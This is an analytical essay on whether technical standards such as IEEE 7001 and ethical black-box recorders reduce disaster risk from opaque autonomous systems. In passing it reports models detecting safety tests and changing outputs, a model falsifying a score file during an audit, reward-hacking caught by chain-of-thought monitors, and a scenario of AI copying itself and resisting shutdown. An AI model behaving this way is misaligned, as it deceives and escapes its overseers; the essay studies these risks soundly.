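# Do technical standards reduce the risk of catastrophe from opaque autonomous systems?

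## What technical standards are, and what they would have to do to prevent a disaster

A technical standard is a written, shared rule for a product, test, process or organisation, meant for repeated use. Standards specify the thread of a screw, the thickness of a boiler plate and the format in which two computers exchange a message. Standards bodies write them by an agreed procedure. The best-known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and, in Europe, CEN-CENELEC.

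In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argue for using standards to help prevent catastrophe, though they acknowledge that perhaps most standards serve to make products work together or to make information easier to get, rather than to improve safety. They propose identifying technical measures that make a catastrophic AI failure less likely, then ensuring that the actors at the frontier of AI development adopt them. Standards connect these two steps by restating loose and varied good practice in terms exact enough for a newcomer to copy and a legislator to cite. The researchers count industry capture and slow procedure among the drawbacks of standards, and they do not claim that standards are the best way to govern a technology, only that private standards are one of the main sources of mandatory safety measures.

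### Standards, laws and company policies

The definition in that post comes from the US government's instruction to federal agencies on the use of standards. The post quotes the 1998 edition. The current one, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), keeps the core wording, which defines a standard as the "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics" for products, their processes and production methods, and related management practices. The definition covers definitions of terms, dimensions, test methods and labels. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's statement of its AI principles is not a technical standard in this sense.

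A standard is set by consensus and approved by a recognised body, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions* from HZN, the Croatian standards institute. Unlike a law, which comes from a public authority and binds everyone within its reach, a standard binds nobody on its own. *Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, likewise describes such standards as voluntary. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) calls them "nominally voluntary", because treaties, national mandates and government purchasing rules can all make a standard hard to refuse.

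A company can weaken its own safety policy without outside approval, whereas a standards body can weaken a standard only if a vote passes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines the voluntary safety commitments of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies write the rules, run the tests and decide how to respond to the results. When Anthropic, one of these developers, revised its safety policy in ways that outside observers read as a weakening, no external body had the standing to object.

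### Four kinds of standard

Information standards define terms and set formats. For example, *International Standards on AI*, a list from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, describes ISO/IEC 23053 as offering a common vocabulary and model for machine-learning systems. Such a standard does not prevent accidents by itself, but laboratories need a shared definition of "failure" before they can pool their records of failures.

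Test and performance standards specify how to measure something, and often what result counts as a pass. The AI Standards Hub gives the example of medical devices, where a standard can set the accuracy a device must reach before hospitals may treat it as safe.

Design and process standards specify how to build a product or which steps its makers must take. Examples include ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle processes of AI systems, and IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems.

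Management-system standards specify how an organisation runs its work rather than what its product must do. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, it requires an organisation to establish roles, risk processes and loops of continuous improvement. A firm could meet these requirements and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on what the model may do.

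The borders between these types of standard are not sharp, and other lists divide them differently. The OECD, for instance, lists interfaces between systems separately. But the border between performance and design standards matters for opaque systems. US trade law requires agencies to base standards on performance rather than design where appropriate, which leaves makers free to find better methods. However, a performance standard is only as good as the measurement behind it. An engineer can measure a beam's strength by loading it until it breaks, but as Rost notes, a test of an AI system can show that a capability is present and cannot show that it is absent. Where nobody can measure the dangerous property, a standard has to address design, process or management instead, and these affect the danger less directly.

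### How a standards body works, and who checks the result

According to ISO, a standard starts as a proposal on which the national standards bodies in the relevant committee vote for three months. It needs a simple majority of the participating members, and at least five of them must actively support the work and nominate experts. A working group of experts, who serve as individuals rather than national delegates, then writes drafts until they agree. The committee comments and votes on the draft as many times as needed. All of ISO's member bodies then vote on it for another three months. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The final text must meet the same thresholds in a two-month yes-or-no vote. The fixed-length votes take eight months in total, not counting drafting. After publication, standards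 bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years, and the AI Standards Hub expects that AI standards will need more frequent review.

The US circular also sets procedural requirements. To count as a voluntary consensus standards body, an organisation must be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, provide due process, hear appeals and seek consensus. The Office of Management and Budget defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity.

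Publishing a standard does not ensure that anyone follows it. Conformity assessment is the checking, by the maker or an outsider, that something meets the standard. It ranges from a supplier's own declaration to laboratory testing and repeated inspection. Certification is the outsider's written result. The body that wrote the standard does not issue it, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* tells readers to find an external certifier. Certifiers must themselves be checked, which is called accreditation. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets out what a certifier must be able to do.

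### Autonomous and opaque systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A program that drafts an email for someone to send is not autonomous in this sense, but it becomes autonomous if it is allowed to send the email, book a flight and pay for it without approval. The definition does not require intelligence, so even a thermostat qualifies. People don't worry about thermostats because it is easy to find out why one switched the heating on.

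A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot find out why it acts as it does. The thermostat is not opaque. Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of opacity is still the usual starting point, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates her three sources of it: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of skill, and the way learning algorithms work at scale.

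Secrecy is the plainest. COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, Rost writes, but trade-secret protection keeps reviewers out. (COMPAS is not autonomous, by the way: a judge still passes the sentence. A system can have either property without the other.)

How opaque a system is depends partly on the skill of the person examining it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2026 paper, stresses that a system may be understandable in principle but still opaque in practice to the person who has to use it. Similarly, an industry is more opaque to a regulator with two engineers on staff than to one with two hundred.

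Opacity is hardest to address when it comes from a model's scale and form. A learned model is a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs were right. An inspector with full access can read every number, but no single number represents a reason for the model's output. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell's description of the problem as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

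Writers disagree about which source of opacity is easiest to cure. The 2018 paper treats secrecy as hard to solve and expects that systems able to explain themselves can deal with the other two sources. Rost takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that a legislature can simply order disclosure, but that an evaluator with access to a frontier model's weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what the model will do. Rost seems closer to right about the largest current models. He also raises a problem that Burrell's list did not cover, which is that some models recognise when they are being tested, and this may change how they behave. He cites work in which frontier models detected safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their outputs. A standard that requires disclosure would do little about this evaluation awareness, though it would do a lot to make COMPAS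 less opaque.

### Catastrophic, systemic and existential risk

People use the terms catastrophic, systemic and existential risk loosely, but they mean different things. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of a vital service. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) refers to devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. Systemic risk is the chance that one failure spreads through connected systems until the whole fails, as when an overloaded power line trips and shifts its load onto the next. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity's prospects never recover. The Black Death, which killed 200 million people according to Hendrycks and colleagues, was catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovered.

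The difference between existential and other catastrophes limits what we can learn from the history of standards. Engineers have usually written safety standards after accidents, using what they learned from the wreckage. That works for boilers, and it can work for a catastrophe that leaves survivors and institutions behind. It cannot work for an existential catastrophe, because the standard would have to be right before the first one happened.

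### Five links between a standard and a disaster that does not happen

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, rightly requires that a credible risk-management standard actually reduce harm. A document can do that only if five conditions are met.

1. The standard names the right danger.
2. Those who create the danger adopt the standard.
3. They follow it in fact, and not only on paper.
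4. Following it changes the system.
5. The change lowers the chance of a disaster, or its size.

A standard can fail at any one of these tasks, including naming the danger. Cihon found in 2019 that ISO's AI work aimed mainly at market efficiency and IEEE's at ethical concerns, which left no one specifically responsible for a culture of safety in fundamental research. That survey is old, but the same pressure remains because committees write about what their members need.

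Adoption looks even weaker. Buyers can insist that a product meet a standard before they purchase it, but they have no such influence over research done in a laboratory years before a sale. Cihon concluded that market forces alone would not spread standards there. In a comment under the 2022 post, he added that standards have trouble influencing the leaders because they mostly spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else. This is a problem if the leaders create the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the application of established risk-management methods to frontier AI as comparatively limited.

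Whether adopters really comply with a standard depends on conformity assessment, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* asks for evidence strong enough to catch both shoddy work and attempts to game the standard. Compliance must also change the system, which depends on how concrete the standard is. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of how to evaluate and govern AI agents, describes the main ISO/IEC and US frameworks as foundational but intentionally high-level. These frameworks do not specify where a program should check that a person has approved an action, how to block an unsafe action, or what records an investigator would need to replay an action, so an organisation can comply in good faith without changing the agent.

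A standard may lead a developer to make a real change that still doesn't prevent a disaster. For example, the developer might add a shutdown control that works but takes ten minutes to reach, when the failure unfolds in two.

The arithmetic of a chain is unforgiving. As an illustration only, with invented numbers, suppose each link holds with a chance of 0.8, given that the ones before it held. The chance that all five hold is

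0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three, though every link on its own looked like a good bet. The result is the chance that the standard works at all, not the share of the risk that it removes. Real links are also matters of degree, since nine developers out of ten may adopt a standard while the tenth causes the accident. What survives these simplifications is that effort belongs at the weakest link. If adoption stands at 0.1, a better-drafted text will hardly move the total.

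### Why direct proof is scarce

When disasters are rare, counting them before and after a standard is adopted is a poor way to find out whether it prevents them. In another invented case, a kind of disaster strikes once in 50 years on average, and a standard is meant to halve that rate to once in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 82 per cent if the standard did nothing and about 90 per cent if it halved the rate, so a decade without one is almost no evidence either way. Telling the two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take several centuries of records, and the technology would change during that time.

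The effect of standards is easier to measure for boilers and aircraft, because thousands of them run at once and small failures are common enough to count. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers and has so far caused no catastrophe.

There is also no control group for measuring a standard's effect. Every firm is supposed to adopt it, so the more it succeeds, the fewer comparable firms remain outside it. Materials, training, laws and public attention change in the same years, and any of them could account for a fall in accidents.

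Comparing firms that adopt a standard with firms that do not can mislead. Careful firms may adopt first because they already do most of what the standard requires, and they would then have fewer accidents than the rest even if the standard had no effect. The bias can run the other way when a firm adopts a standard to repair its reputation after an accident. Rost faces a similar problem in his comparison of six ways of governing AI. The weakest arrangements oversee the most capable systems, so he cannot tell whether the capability or the weak design explains the strain. In his 2022 comment, Cihon called measuring the efficacy of engagement in standards "itself a challenging question" and suggested that companies publish what they do in standards bodies so that researchers would at least have data.

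Researchers can sometimes still estimate a standard's effect by making comparisons. If governments adopt the same rule at different dates, the later adopters serve as a rough control group for the earlier ones. If records cover the same firm before and after it adopted a standard, comparing the two periods removes at least the lasting differences between firms. More often, the evidence covers only one step between a standard and its effect on disasters, such as how many firms adopted it, what inspectors found, or whether the machine changed. Researchers can also study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, in place of disasters because near misses are far more numerous. A known weakness of this approach is that if small and large accidents have different causes, small ones can become rarer while the conditions for a large one build up.

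## Why opacity in autonomous systems may raise the risk of disaster

Near misses are only useful if investigators can find out what nearly went wrong, and with an opaque system they often can't. This difficulty is one part of a broader argument that opacity makes disasters more likely. Different writers make different parts of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Designers cannot predict how an opaque system will behave outside the conditions in which they tested it.
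2. When the system fails, engineers cannot diagnose the fault, so the fault recurs.
3. Operators cannot judge when to rely on the system, so they trust it too much or too little.
4. Overseers cannot tell a well-behaved system from one that only appears well behaved.
5. Opaque systems interact with one another faster than people can step in.

If all this is true, an organisation that puts such systems in charge of something dangerous runs a higher risk of disaster than if it could inspect them.

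### How good the premises are

Testers know how a large learned model behaves in the cases they tried, but they have to guess about the rest. Nobody has a theory of these models comparable to the theory of steel that lets an engineer work out how a bridge will bear an untried load. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) write in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and that larger models are more robust in some respects but no better, or even worse, in others.

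The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) writes in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that after a failure it can be unclear whether the error came from a sensor, biased training data, a hostile input or something else. Engineers can retrain the model on the case that went wrong, but they may not know whether they have removed the fault or only one instance of it. Maas adds that for some applications nobody knows what a near-accident would look like, so there are few warnings before a large failure. That makes it easier for an organisation to slide into what sociologists, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, called the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes this as a drift in which people come to treat an unsafe practice as normal because no disaster has followed.

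The evidence on trust is mostly about overtrust. People who work with automated safety systems can come to trust them blindly, which researchers call automation bias. In the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them, and Maas cites these incidents as a case of operators approving wrong actions out of habit. The incidents show overtrust, but it is less clear that they show the effect of opacity, because an operator who approves everything out of habit would not have read an explanation either.

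Overseers have to judge a system by its behaviour in tests, which can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use if the system can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness). They also cannot easily check how the developer ran those tests. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that frontier developers' safety practices and testing procedures are often opaque too.

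A person who only watches a system and can interrupt it is little help if the system causes harm faster than she can react. The usual example is the 2010 flash crash, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) attributes partly to trading algorithms that were each working as intended.

### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of how such failures spread began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Systems are prone to such accidents when they are interactively complex, meaning that separate failures can combine in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no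 slack between parts, so trouble in one quickly spreads to the next. *Normal Accidents*, a note from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), counts many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a process there must finish within a certain time once it has begun.

Ohio University's *Book Review* of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes the sequence at Three Mile Island. About a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably caused a false control signal, and two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have revealed this. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. A control panel light showed that the valve had received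 the signal to close, but the valve had not closed. All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the core's capacity.

Engineers understood each of those parts, but the operators did not understand the whole system during the minutes when they needed to. The review quotes the book's phrase for this, "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". Investigators could later reconstruct what had happened, whereas a learned model may remain opaque even after an accident.

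Calling such an accident "normal" means that its possibility is built into the system, though the accident may still be very rare.

Maas argues that AI systems fit the theory at least as well as nuclear plants do. They are complex and opaque, and because they act faster than older technologies, they are more tightly coupled once connected to markets, networks or weapons. The people who run them also have aims besides safety. For instance, a team near a deadline finds it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks minor. Competition makes these problems worse. Maas also argues that engineers cannot solve them simply by adding safeguards, because every extra monitor or automatic cut-out is another part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly.

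He makes an exception where a slow human organisation acts on the output, as when a court considers a risk score, because there is time to catch errors. COMPAS can therefore be opaque and unjust without being able to set off a cascade. He also expects fewer problems where everyone involved wants safe operation, as in healthcare or transport, than on a battlefield.

Normal accident theory has serious critics. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that it confuses reliability with safety. A part can meet its specification every time and still contribute to an accident because the specification was wrong for the situation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same point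 to AI. If accidents can happen while every component meets its specification, a standard that covers only single models does not address part of the danger.

The theory has also been only partly applied to AI. Maas shows that AI systems share the general features of accident-prone systems, but does not trace how a particular deployment would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying the theory to a given deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives part of this account for agents that work together. These agents are coupled because they rely on one another. An error spreads because each agent acts on what the others have done, even when those actions are harmful.

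### From systemic to existential risk

So far the argument reaches systemic failure at most, from which survivors can rebuild. To get to existential risk, the argument needs four more premises:

6. The systems are capable enough to do harm that people cannot contain.
7. Organisations have deployed them widely, including in vital roles.
8. The systems pursue aims that diverge from those of their operators.
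9. Humanity has no means of recovering once things have gone wrong.

Bengio and colleagues expect future systems to be skilled at hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. They warn that competition could push companies, governments and armies to hand over important functions to these systems and cut back on costly human checks, since those that refuse may lose out to those that don't. Systems can develop unintended aims because the reward signal used in training usually fails to capture the whole objective and training data never covers every situation. People could fail to regain control if the systems copied themselves across many servers, as computer worms do, and resisted attempts to stop them.

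Opacity could keep people from noticing diverging aims while they can still do something about them, though it does not produce any of these four conditions. A fully transparent system with harmful aims would still be dangerous, but its developer would have a chance to find those aims before release.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act applies the label to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The label depends on what a model can do and does not require evidence that a failure would spread.

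### How much of a model people can now read

The argument would be much weaker if overseers could look inside a model and see what it was about to do. They can see more than they could in 2024. In July 2026, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic published a striking method for doing so in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every position in the text. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to one of these lists would alter the model's final layer, at that position and at later ones. It then averages the effect over positions and over a thousand sample texts:

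J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t, and E is the average. The researchers multiply a list by J_ℓ and then apply the model's last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the current activity disposes the model to write, now or later. Averaging separates these general dispositions from what matters only in one particular text.

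The J-lens readings include words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a model that is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the reading partway through, and the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to 6, so the pattern was part of the computation. The method is also useful in safety audits. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, and "manipulation" appeared in the reading as it wrote the false values.

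This is a real but limited advance. The patterns that the lens picks out hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. With those patterns removed, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. Much of its behaviour therefore bypasses what the lens can read. According to the paper, the lens also names only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and produces some readings that nobody can interpret. The researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, partly because a harmful habit that training has reinforced enough might run automatically and never show up. Anthropic has released code and a demonstration on open models, so outsiders can check at least some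 of the results. Some scepticism is still natural. *J-Space* (2026), an article by an outside commentator, points out that many earlier papers had also claimed to read a language model's mind.

An easier approach is to read what the model writes while it works. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate reasoning, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this text can be informative. In a transformer, the usual design of a language model, results can only get from a late layer back to an early one through the written text. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. Models also often write out their reasoning on easier tasks that don't require it. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" before they exploited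 a flaw in a task.

The same researchers, who include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, call the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct results may let a model's written reasoning drift away from readable English. Training that rewards pleasant-looking reasoning may make the text less faithful. New designs may let a model reason at length internally without writing any of it down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company judged Astra to be better aligned overall.

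According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI's Astra used looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for chain-of-thought monitorability. Such a standard would need a way to measure monitorability, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) described measuring it efficiently as an open problem. The paper proposes two proxies: legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer.

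### Objections and replies

Many disasters have involved technologies that engineers understood well. Perrow himself denies that Chernobyl, Fukushima and Bhopal were normal accidents. He blames management, and notes that Fukushima's operator eventually admitted it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Defenders of the opacity argument can reply that they call opacity only one cause of disasters among several, so disasters with other causes don't refute them. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If ignored warnings are behind many industrial disasters, a readable model will mainly produce more warnings to ignore, unless the organisation using it acts on what it learns.

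People are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a pilot's reasoning directly and pilots cannot always explain what they did. Societies manage this by examining people, limiting their authority, requiring second signatures and auditing the books, and many of these measures could work for AI systems. But copies of a model lack the variety found among people. One surgeon's bad habit harms her own patients, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can replicate AI systems by the millions. A single trigger could therefore make millions of copies fail in the same way, which is a common-cause failure. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, but very little of how these models do.

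The comparison with medicines is harder to dismiss. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, even when nobody knows how the drugs work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane explained its main mechanism only in 1971. By the same reasoning, a large trial might be enough to approve opaque software.

Trials are enough for some software. A program that reads one kind of X-ray, in hospitals like those where doctors tested it, is in much the same position as a drug. But trials work for drugs because of several conditions that autonomous systems can fail to meet. Later patients resemble those in the trial, whereas an agent that acts on the open internet will soon meet situations unlike any in its trial. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial. Its harms usually come one patient at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern and regulators can withdraw it. And the trial only has to rule out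 fairly common harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the trial shows with 95 per cent confidence that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. That is useful when the harm is a rash, but it offers little comfort about a system whose first serious failure could take down a hospital network.

Finally, an explanation may be false, or it may be true but useless. The panel light at Three Mile Island was a kind of explanation, and it misled the people who relied on it. Korbak and colleagues warn that an AI model's chain of thought can likewise look harmless while harmful reasoning happens elsewhere in the model, which would give overseers a false sense of safety. The best response is to test an explanation by changing the supposed reason, as in the experiment with the spider and the ant. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the explanation deserves some trust. But even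 an explanation that passes this test is useless if it arrives too late or reaches someone without the authority to stop the system.

### The weakest premise

Of the five premises that lead to disaster, the one about speed gives the least support to the claim that opacity is to blame. A trading program with only fifty readable lines can still act before anyone can stop it. Reading the code beforehand would help people predict what the program does alone, but would help much less in predicting what it does in a market full of other programs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) derives several remedies from Maas's analysis, including making AI interpretable, keeping it out of some important functions, and restricting its autonomy or speed. Only interpretability addresses opacity, and the other measures would be worth having even if every model were transparent.

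The premise about overseers is better supported. Chain-of-thought monitoring got worse with at least one leading model, and the J-lens is not yet good enough to replace it. Developers therefore have no reliable way to show that a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so.

The weakest premise in the longer argument about existential risk is that humanity could not recover. No event so far has tested this premise, and it requires capability, deployment and diverging aims to occur together on a scale nobody has seen. Opacity would delay recovery because people cannot start fixing a fault until they find it. Showing that recovery would be impossible requires a separate argument about what the systems could do to prevent it. The case that opacity raises the risk of a large but survivable disaster is much stronger, though nobody has been able to quantify the increase.

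## Standards that make a system record and explain its actions

An obvious remedy for opacity is to require systems to keep records and explain themselves. IEEE 7001-2021, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is a general rule of this kind. IEEE's board approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It covers machines such as driverless cars and care robots and software such as chatbots, and anyone can read it for free. Its catalogue record gives an ambitious purpose, that it should "always be possible to understand why and how the system behaved" (IEEE, 2022).

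### Turning transparency into something testable

Alan Winfield, a roboticist, chaired the working group that wrote the standard. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the thinking behind the draft in *IEEE P7001*. Transparency was already the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines, appearing in 73 of the 84 sets in an earlier survey. But the guidelines defined it too vaguely and inconsistently for engineers to build to it or inspectors to check it.

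Transparency comes in degrees, although it can't be physically measured the way energy consumption can. After an accident, an investigator may be able to discover nothing, or may have a detailed timeline of events. The working group therefore set thresholds on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). Each level describes a property, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. The scale is an ordered checklist, so level 4 does not mean twice as transparent as level 2.

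The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and take a form that means something to the person who receives it. Since different people need different things, the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- Users need to understand what the system is doing and why.
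- The general public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels this can include source code and details of the training data.
- Accident investigators need records of what the system did.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need all of this, plus evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

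A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a decent manual complies. Winfield and colleagues accept that a claim of compliance alone would therefore mislead, so they want makers to state the system's level for every group.

### What a care robot would score

The levels below are for robots and follow the shortened version in the 2021 paper. That paper does not define level 5 for users, so the definition here comes from the summary of the IEEE scale in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

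| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive or simulated version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions |
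| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative. The users' levels are not, so a maker can offer the simulation without the printed manual.

In an invented example, a care robot that brings an elderly woman her pills backs into her one evening, and she falls. The robot comes with a manual and an online simulation. It uses a language model to answer aloud when she asks why it did something, but it can't answer "what if" questions. The robot films its surroundings and logs its sensor readings, commands, movements and decisions, with a reason for each decision, all in the maker's own file format.

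This robot scores only 2 for investigators. It already records its decisions and the reasons for them, but level 3 also requires a standard format, and the maker cannot skip a level. Switching to a standard format would raise the score from 2 to 4. The format requirement is sensible because investigators may struggle with a file that only the maker can read. However, a robot that recorded no reasons could also score 2.

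For users, the robot meets levels 1 and 2, and apparently level 3. Level 3 is doubtful because the language model may be inventing a plausible reason after the event. The robot has the function that the level's wording requires, but an invented reason would fail the definition's requirement of honesty. To settle the score, an assessor would have to find out whether the stated reason was the real one.

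Scoring an existing machine like this is called a System Transparency Assessment. A maker can also use the scales before building anything, to write a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional company, nextVac, that plans a cleaning robot for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for investigators and writes that it doesn't need level 4 because the robot will have few behaviours and will not learn. Specifying early matters because transparency has to be part of the design. Writing down the justification also lets critics dispute it. But IEEE 7001 does not set the level that a dangerous system must reach. The paper leaves that choice to an ethical risk assessment, so a careless maker could choose a low level and still comply.

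### The flight recorder and the ethical black box

The investigators' scale borrows from aviation. Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early ones stored little more than time, navigation data, the position of the control surfaces and the pilot's control movements. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. A recorder can help to prevent later crashes, though not the one it records, if investigators recover the data and somebody acts on their findings.

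*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed the same kind of device for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the system's internal state. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wants the law to require one in every robot and in some AI systems.

The 2022 paper turned the proposal into a draft standard for social robots, which interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the recorder's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. The suggested default is to log movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and user commands as they occur. One sample entry for a small wheeled robot contains eight infrared readings, the wheel angles, and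 a numerical code for the decision to turn left, followed by the reason "obstacle detected".

The draft requires less than this example suggests. Apart from bookkeeping such as the time and a checksum, every field in an operating record is optional, including the decision and its reason, so a maker could conform with an almost empty log. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but it is non-cryptographic, so anyone who altered a record on purpose could compute a new one. Two seconds may be fine for a toy, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in that time. *Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 study from the same research programme, sensibly calls for separate recorder standards for vehicles, healthcare robots and toys.

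Researchers have tried out the recorder in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a robotic frame on the upper body. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the log. An article from bidt, a Bavarian research institute, points out that air accident investigators don't rely on the flight recorder alone either. A role-play can reveal problems with the procedure but cannot show that recorders make accidents rarer.

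### Why a record of events may not explain them

According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators of driverless car accidents were often voluntarily given data from the cars' simple recorders, but the data showed only what had gone wrong, not why.

A log might show that a pedestrian came into the camera's view and that the car braked two seconds later. The software may have classified her as a shadow, or it may have recognised her and wrongly predicted that she would stop at the kerb. It may also have issued the correct command, but a fault delayed the brakes. Each cause needs a different repair. Engineers could distinguish these cases if the log also recorded the software's intermediate outputs, such as "pedestrian, will stop". But if a learned model produced the wrong label, the log would show the label and not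 why the model produced it.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper, was more optimistic. It argued that a recorder could store the successive states of a robot's "ethical governor", the module that evaluates whether an action is permissible, and so let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a governor that works through explicit rules, because a person can read each step. But researchers can so far read only a small part of a language model's internal states.

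With a learned model, it may be more useful to record the exact model version, its inputs and its random settings so that investigators can run it again. They can then change one input at a time and see whether the behaviour changes, a test that Winikoff and colleagues also recommend for explanations. Replaying an agent is harder if it acted on live websites or with other agents, because investigators would have to reconstruct those too.

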